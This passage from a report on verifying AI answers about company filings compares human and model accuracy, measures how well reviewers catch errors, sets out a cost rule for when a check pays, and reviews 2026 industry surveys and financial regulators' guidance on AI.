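| | Right final number, % | Right calculation, % | Agreement between two people, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| First professional | 92.25 | 89.44 | 92.65 (final number) |
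| Second professional | 90.06 | 85.53 | |
| Untrained workers, average | 50.68 | 48.17 | about 60 |

The professionals averaged 91.16% on the final number. The untrained workers got about half the questions wrong, and asking a second worker would not have helped much. Two workers agreed about 60% of the time, but both could have been right on at most 50.68% of the questions, so they must have agreed on a wrong answer for at least 9% of them.

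The professionals also agreed on some answers that the test marked wrong. Both were right on at most 90.06% of the questions, which leaves at least 2.6% where they gave the same "wrong" answer. They may have misread those questions in the same way, or the reference answers may have been wrong. Tang and colleagues later corrected 6.8% of the reference answers they checked in two datasets based on company reports, so the professionals' true accuracy could be a few points higher than their scores. The 2.6% figure is approximate because the percentages don't match whole numbers out of the 200 sampled questions, and the scores may not all cover the same questions.

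People do worse when they have to search a full annual report, even with plenty of time. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* uses a human baseline of 82.8% accuracy, with 2.8% of claims unsupported by the report. The annotators worked full-time for several weeks and were told to double-check every answer. Some of the reports exceed 700 pages. The paper treats the baseline as an upper limit for analysts, who usually have less time.

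The annotators and the models made some of the same mistakes. Both mistook one business segment's figures for the whole company's, especially when the table was in a section about a single division. Annotators who searched a PDF by keyword sometimes found half of a table and missed the heading or footnote on the page before. When the researchers reviewed disputed answers, they revised 67 for leaving something out and 15 for including unsupported claims.

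Three models scored higher than the annotators, led by Claude Opus 4.6 with 88.4%. But the models' scores exclude questions where the search failed to find the evidence, while the annotators had to find it themselves. The paper attributes 48.9% of the 20,682 failures by 20 models to the search. If every model answered all 2,967 questions, the search failed on about 17% of attempts, and Claude Opus 4.6 would have got only about 73% right overall. The search was deliberately simple, so a better one would narrow the gap between 73% and 88.4%.

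### How often reviewers catch a wrong answer

People seem to be worse at checking someone else's answer than at working one out themselves. In tests by He and colleagues on mostly Chinese financial documents, people found 44% of the reasoning and calculation errors. In an experiment by Zheng and colleagues on everyday decisions, people caught 61% of the responses that contained a planted error, or 48% if they had first answered the assistant's clarifying questions.

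Neither experiment had accountants check a model's figures against a filing, and there is little direct evidence on that task. *Man Versus Machine* (2022), by Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, found that auditors had the opposite problem, too little trust in AI. When auditors received evidence that contradicted a company's estimate, they proposed smaller corrections if it came from their firm's AI system than if the same evidence came from a human specialist. A reviewer could similarly dismiss a correct warning from an automatic check.

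Reviewers may also become less alert as systems improve, because they see fewer errors. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searched for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reading accounts is different from scanning images, but someone who has approved 50 correct figures in a row may well look less closely at the next one.

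### Working out the figure first

A reviewer who calculates the figure before seeing the model's answer can't be swayed by it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this idea in *To Trust or to Think*, using decisions about food. Some people had to decide for themselves before they saw the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait or ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation. People liked the most effective designs least, so a firm's reviewers may try to avoid them.

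This design helps reviewers catch wrong formulas. Suppose a model reports that Larkfield's operating margin before restructuring charges rose by 1.0 percentage point. A reviewer who starts from that answer may confirm that 550, 480 and the two revenue figures are in the table, then approve the answer. A reviewer who starts from the question has to decide what "before restructuring charges" means, and is more likely to add back the $96 million.

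When a reviewer and the model disagree, someone should check the filing rather than automatically accept the reviewer's answer. Suppose a model answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly and a reviewer gets 91% right, about what professionals scored on FinQA. The reviewer would disagree with about 86 of the model's right answers and at most 50 of its wrong ones, so the reviewer would be wrong in most disagreements. Always accepting the reviewer's answer would lower accuracy from 95% to 91%.

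### Showing the source and planting errors

Showing the source cell beside each figure saves the reviewer from searching for it. The evidence for this design is indirect, but the annotators' mistakes suggest that the display should also include the row label, column heading, unit, company and section title, even if some of these are on an earlier page. A cell that contains only "480" doesn't show whether the figure is for the right year or for the whole company.

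The display should include the formula too, because the source cells alone won't reveal the missing $96 million in the Larkfield calculation.

A firm can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some in the answers they check. This may also keep reviewers alert, because they see errors more often. The planted errors should resemble the system's real ones, such as a figure from the year before, a segment total in place of the company total, or millions labeled as thousands. Obvious errors would make reviewers look better than they are, as stray decimals did for Claude Sonnet 4 in Panda's tests.

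Planting errors costs money because someone has to review them. Adding 50 errors to a batch of 1,000 answers would cost $500 at $10 per check. The firm also needs a record of every planted error so that it can restore the original answers before anyone uses them.

Even a fairly small test is informative. If reviewers catch 32 of 40 planted errors, the 95% Wilson interval for their detection rate runs from about 65% to 90%.

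### When a check is worth its cost

A check pays for itself when

chance of error × detection rate × loss from an error > cost of the check.

The detection rate is the share of wrong answers that the reviewer finds and corrects. If a check costs $10, an error would cost $1,000 and the reviewer catches 80% of errors, the threshold is

10 / (0.80 × 1,000) = 1.25%.

A $10 check prevents an average loss of $40 when an answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, but only $8 when the chance is 1%. The table shows the chance of error above which a check is worth its cost, for other losses and detection rates. The two lower detection rates are those of the people tested by Zheng and colleagues and by He and colleagues.

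| Loss from an error | 80% detected | 61% detected | 44% detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 12.5% | 16.4% | 22.7% |
| $1,000 | 1.25% | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| $10,000 | 0.13% | 0.16% | 0.23% |

The threshold depends far more on the loss from an error than on the detection rate. For a $1,000 loss, any detection rate from 65% to 90% gives a threshold between 1.1% and 1.5%, so a firm can use the rule with only a rough idea of its reviewers' skill. The rule is much less useful if the firm doesn't know whether an error would cost $100 or $10,000. The loss can also vary with how a figure is used. A wrong debt ratio may cost little in an analyst's private notes but a great deal in a loan decision.

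Chen and colleagues paid the people who wrote FinQA's questions an average of $35 an hour. At that rate, $10 buys about 17 minutes of checking, which may be enough for a sum on one page but probably not for a comparison of five companies. Longer questions are therefore more expensive to check, and their answers are also more likely to be wrong.

The rule assumes that reviewers never spoil a right answer. If they wrongly change 1% of right answers, and those mistakes also cost $1,000 each, the threshold roughly doubles:

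(10 + 0.01 × 1,000) / ((0.80 + 0.01) × 1,000) ≈ 2.5%.

The effect is much larger if a reviewer's own answer always replaces the model's. If the reviewer is right 91% of the time on every kind of question, the check is worthwhile only when the model's chance of error exceeds 10%. That threshold is the reviewer's 9% error rate plus one percentage point to cover the cost of the check.

A second review is harder to justify because the first has already removed most of the errors. If 10% of answers are wrong and the first reviewer catches 80% of them, 2% of answers are still wrong. With the same costs, another review is worth $10 if it also catches 80% of the remaining errors. But the first reviewer missed these errors, so they may be harder to spot. If the second reviewer catches only 40% of them, the threshold rises to 2.5%, which is above the 2% error rate, so the review costs more than it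 saves.

To skip checks under this rule, a firm needs good evidence that the chance of error is below the threshold. For a threshold of 1.25%, that would take about 240 correct test answers in a row (0.9875²⁴⁰ ≈ 5%), on questions like the ones the firm plans to leave unchecked.

### Surveys of errors that escaped review

Two surveys from 2026 suggest that AI errors often get past reviewers, but their sponsors sell tools for preventing such errors. Neither survey shows what share of AI answers are wrong.

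The larger headline figure comes from Macabacus, which sells software for building and checking financial models and presentations. Macabacus' *62% of financial services professionals* (2026) announces its report *GenAI for Financial Services: Velocity and Verification*, and the announcement's title is about errors that reached a client. Randall (2026) reports more fully, in *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error*, that 62% of respondents believed an error had reached a client or an internal decision-maker in the past year. The figure could therefore include errors that never left the firm.

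Many respondents were also guessing. According to Randall, 46% of those who believed an error had escaped chose the answer "probably, but no one noticed". That would be about 29% of everyone surveyed, leaving 33% who were more definite that an error had escaped. Macabacus surveyed its own users. It has 75,000 of them, but its announcement does not say how many replied.

Workiva, which sells software for company reporting, published *The Verification Gap* in August. In Workiva's *One in Four Executives Say AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences* (2026), 26% of executives reported that internal audits had detected AI errors that reached external audiences or board members. The figure includes errors that only the board saw. It is stronger evidence than a suspicion that something went wrong, because audits had found the errors.

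The size of Workiva's survey sample is unclear. Workiva reports surveying 2,272 finance, risk and sustainability professionals, 847 of them top executives, plus 367 institutional investors. Associations Now (2026) reports more than 2,700 professionals, including legal staff, and attributes the 26% figure to all respondents rather than to executives.

Surveys of this kind are weak evidence of how often a system is wrong, because they count one escaped error the same as a hundred. Suppose a team sends out 1,000 AI-generated figures a year, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of still being wrong after review. The chance that at least one error escapes that year is 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), almost the same as Macabacus's headline figure. The surveys also cover AI-generated content in general, so some of the errors may not involve numbers from a filing.

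Randall reports that 85% of respondents to Macabacus's survey spent at least 30 minutes checking AI-generated work before it went to a client. Only 23% of firms had a full set of safeguards, including approved tools, accuracy checks and a structured review. Among people who used AI daily or weekly, 36% worked at firms with no safeguards.

AI had made 43% of junior staff (analysts and associates) more confident in their models and presentations, compared with 29% of senior staff (vice presidents and directors). Randall sees this gap as a way for errors to slip through. But senior staff usually review the work, and it helps if reviewers are sceptical. The gap is a problem mainly if junior staff check their own work less carefully because they expect someone else to catch the errors.

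Workiva's report, as quoted by Associations Now, found the reverse pattern, with executives more likely than practitioners to be "very confident" in AI output that goes into annual reports without human review. Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* reports that 45% of executives were very confident in such output and 39% were somewhat confident. The two surveys asked different questions of different people, so they don't settle whether seniority makes people more trusting.

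Readers of company reports are warier. According to FM magazine's *AI errors and poor data quality fuel investor scrutiny*, 89% of investors surveyed by Workiva were concerned about the accuracy of AI-generated information in disclosures, and 47% looked for errors.

### What is required and what is advised

The rules that bind firms today are mostly general ones about supervision, risk management and audit evidence, and the documents that discuss AI in detail are usually non-binding advice.

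| Document or rule | Status in December 2026 | What it means for language models |
|---|---|---|
| FINRA's supervision rules | Required | Apply whatever technology a brokerage firm uses |
| FINRA's December 2025 oversight report | Advice | Suggests testing, record-keeping and human review |
| US guidance on bank models | Advice | Excludes generative AI and agents |
| Singapore's AI guidelines | Supervisory expectations, from October 2027 | Cover all forms of AI |
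| UK and US auditing standards | Required | Auditors stay responsible for their evidence |
| UK and US audit regulators' papers on AI | Advice or information | Discuss documentation and supervision |

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms, published its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* in December 2025. In it, FINRA reminds firms that existing rules apply to generative AI, so a firm that uses a chatbot to summarize a company's accounts still has to supervise that work. The report creates no new legal requirements, but FINRA suggests that firms test such tools for accuracy and reliability, keep logs of prompts and outputs, record which model version they used, and have people check the output regularly for errors.

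**US banks.** Banks have limited specific guidance on language models. The main document on testing banks' models was a 2011 Federal Reserve letter, SR 11-7, until *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it on April 17, 2026. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), and expects it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

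The new guidance on model risk does not cover the systems that answer questions about filings. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* quotes the OCC's explanation that generative and agentic AI models are outside the guidance's scope because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance is not enforceable even for the models it covers. Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes an FDIC statement that banks will face no supervisory criticism for failing to follow it.

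Banks still need controls when they use language models. Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm, notes that these models remain subject to the general risk-management and governance expectations for banks. A bank that lends on the basis of a misread balance sheet could have to explain its controls to a supervisor. The regulators plan to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including generative AI, so more specific guidance may follow.

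**Singapore.** The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, issued final guidelines on October 7, 2026, for all financial institutions and all forms of AI. Under the guidelines, institutions should assign clear responsibility for AI risks, manage those risks throughout a system's life, and cover AI bought from other companies, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). Their effort should be in proportion to the risk.

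The MAS guidelines are not yet in effect. The expectations on oversight and risk-management systems start on October 7, 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The controls most relevant to checking answers, which cover a system's life cycle and the institution's ability to manage it, start a year later. MAS also plans to consult in 2027 on what further guidance firms need for agents (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*).

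MAS's November 2025 draft covered human review in more detail than the US bank guidance. Mondaq's *Navigating AI risk management in financial institutions in Singapore* reports that MAS expected human oversight to allow for decision fatigue and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. MAS also expected institutions to document when people intervened and to test generative AI for invented information. Under this approach, a bank couldn't treat a reviewer's signature as proof that someone had checked the answer properly. The final wording may differ.

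According to Mondo Visione, MAS's draft also called for institutions to assess each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how heavily they rely on it, then apply controls in proportion. Impact corresponds to the loss in the checking rule. The draft gave no formula, so an institution could use the rule to explain why it reviews some answers and not others.

Audit regulators' guidance applies to auditors, not to analysts who later read the audited accounts. In June 2025 the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, published guidance on AI in audits, with a worked example and advice on what to document. The guidance adds no new requirements to the auditing standards. The FRC also reviewed the six largest UK audit firms and reported that they did not formally monitor how their automated tools affected audit quality.

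In a July 2024 paper, staff of the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) reported that audit firms were using generative AI mainly for administrative work and research. The firms told the staff that people remained responsible for the results. The paper sets no rules, but the PCAOB's auditing standards are binding. Whether or not they use AI, auditors must supervise the work and obtain enough reliable evidence for their conclusions.

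### Accuracy by question type

None of these documents appears to require a firm to report accuracy separately for lookup questions, long calculations and questions that use mixed evidence. The nearest match is in a review of banks' practices that MAS published in December 2024. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted MAS artificial intelligence model risk management observations for financial institutions* describes tests that include "sub-population assessments", stress tests and checks of how results change when inputs change.

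A sub-population is often a group of customers, such as borrowers of a certain age. A bank could group questions in the same way, testing a system separately on short and long calculations, or on large and small companies. The review only describes practices that MAS observed, so a bank would not break any rule by ignoring it and publishing only an overall score.
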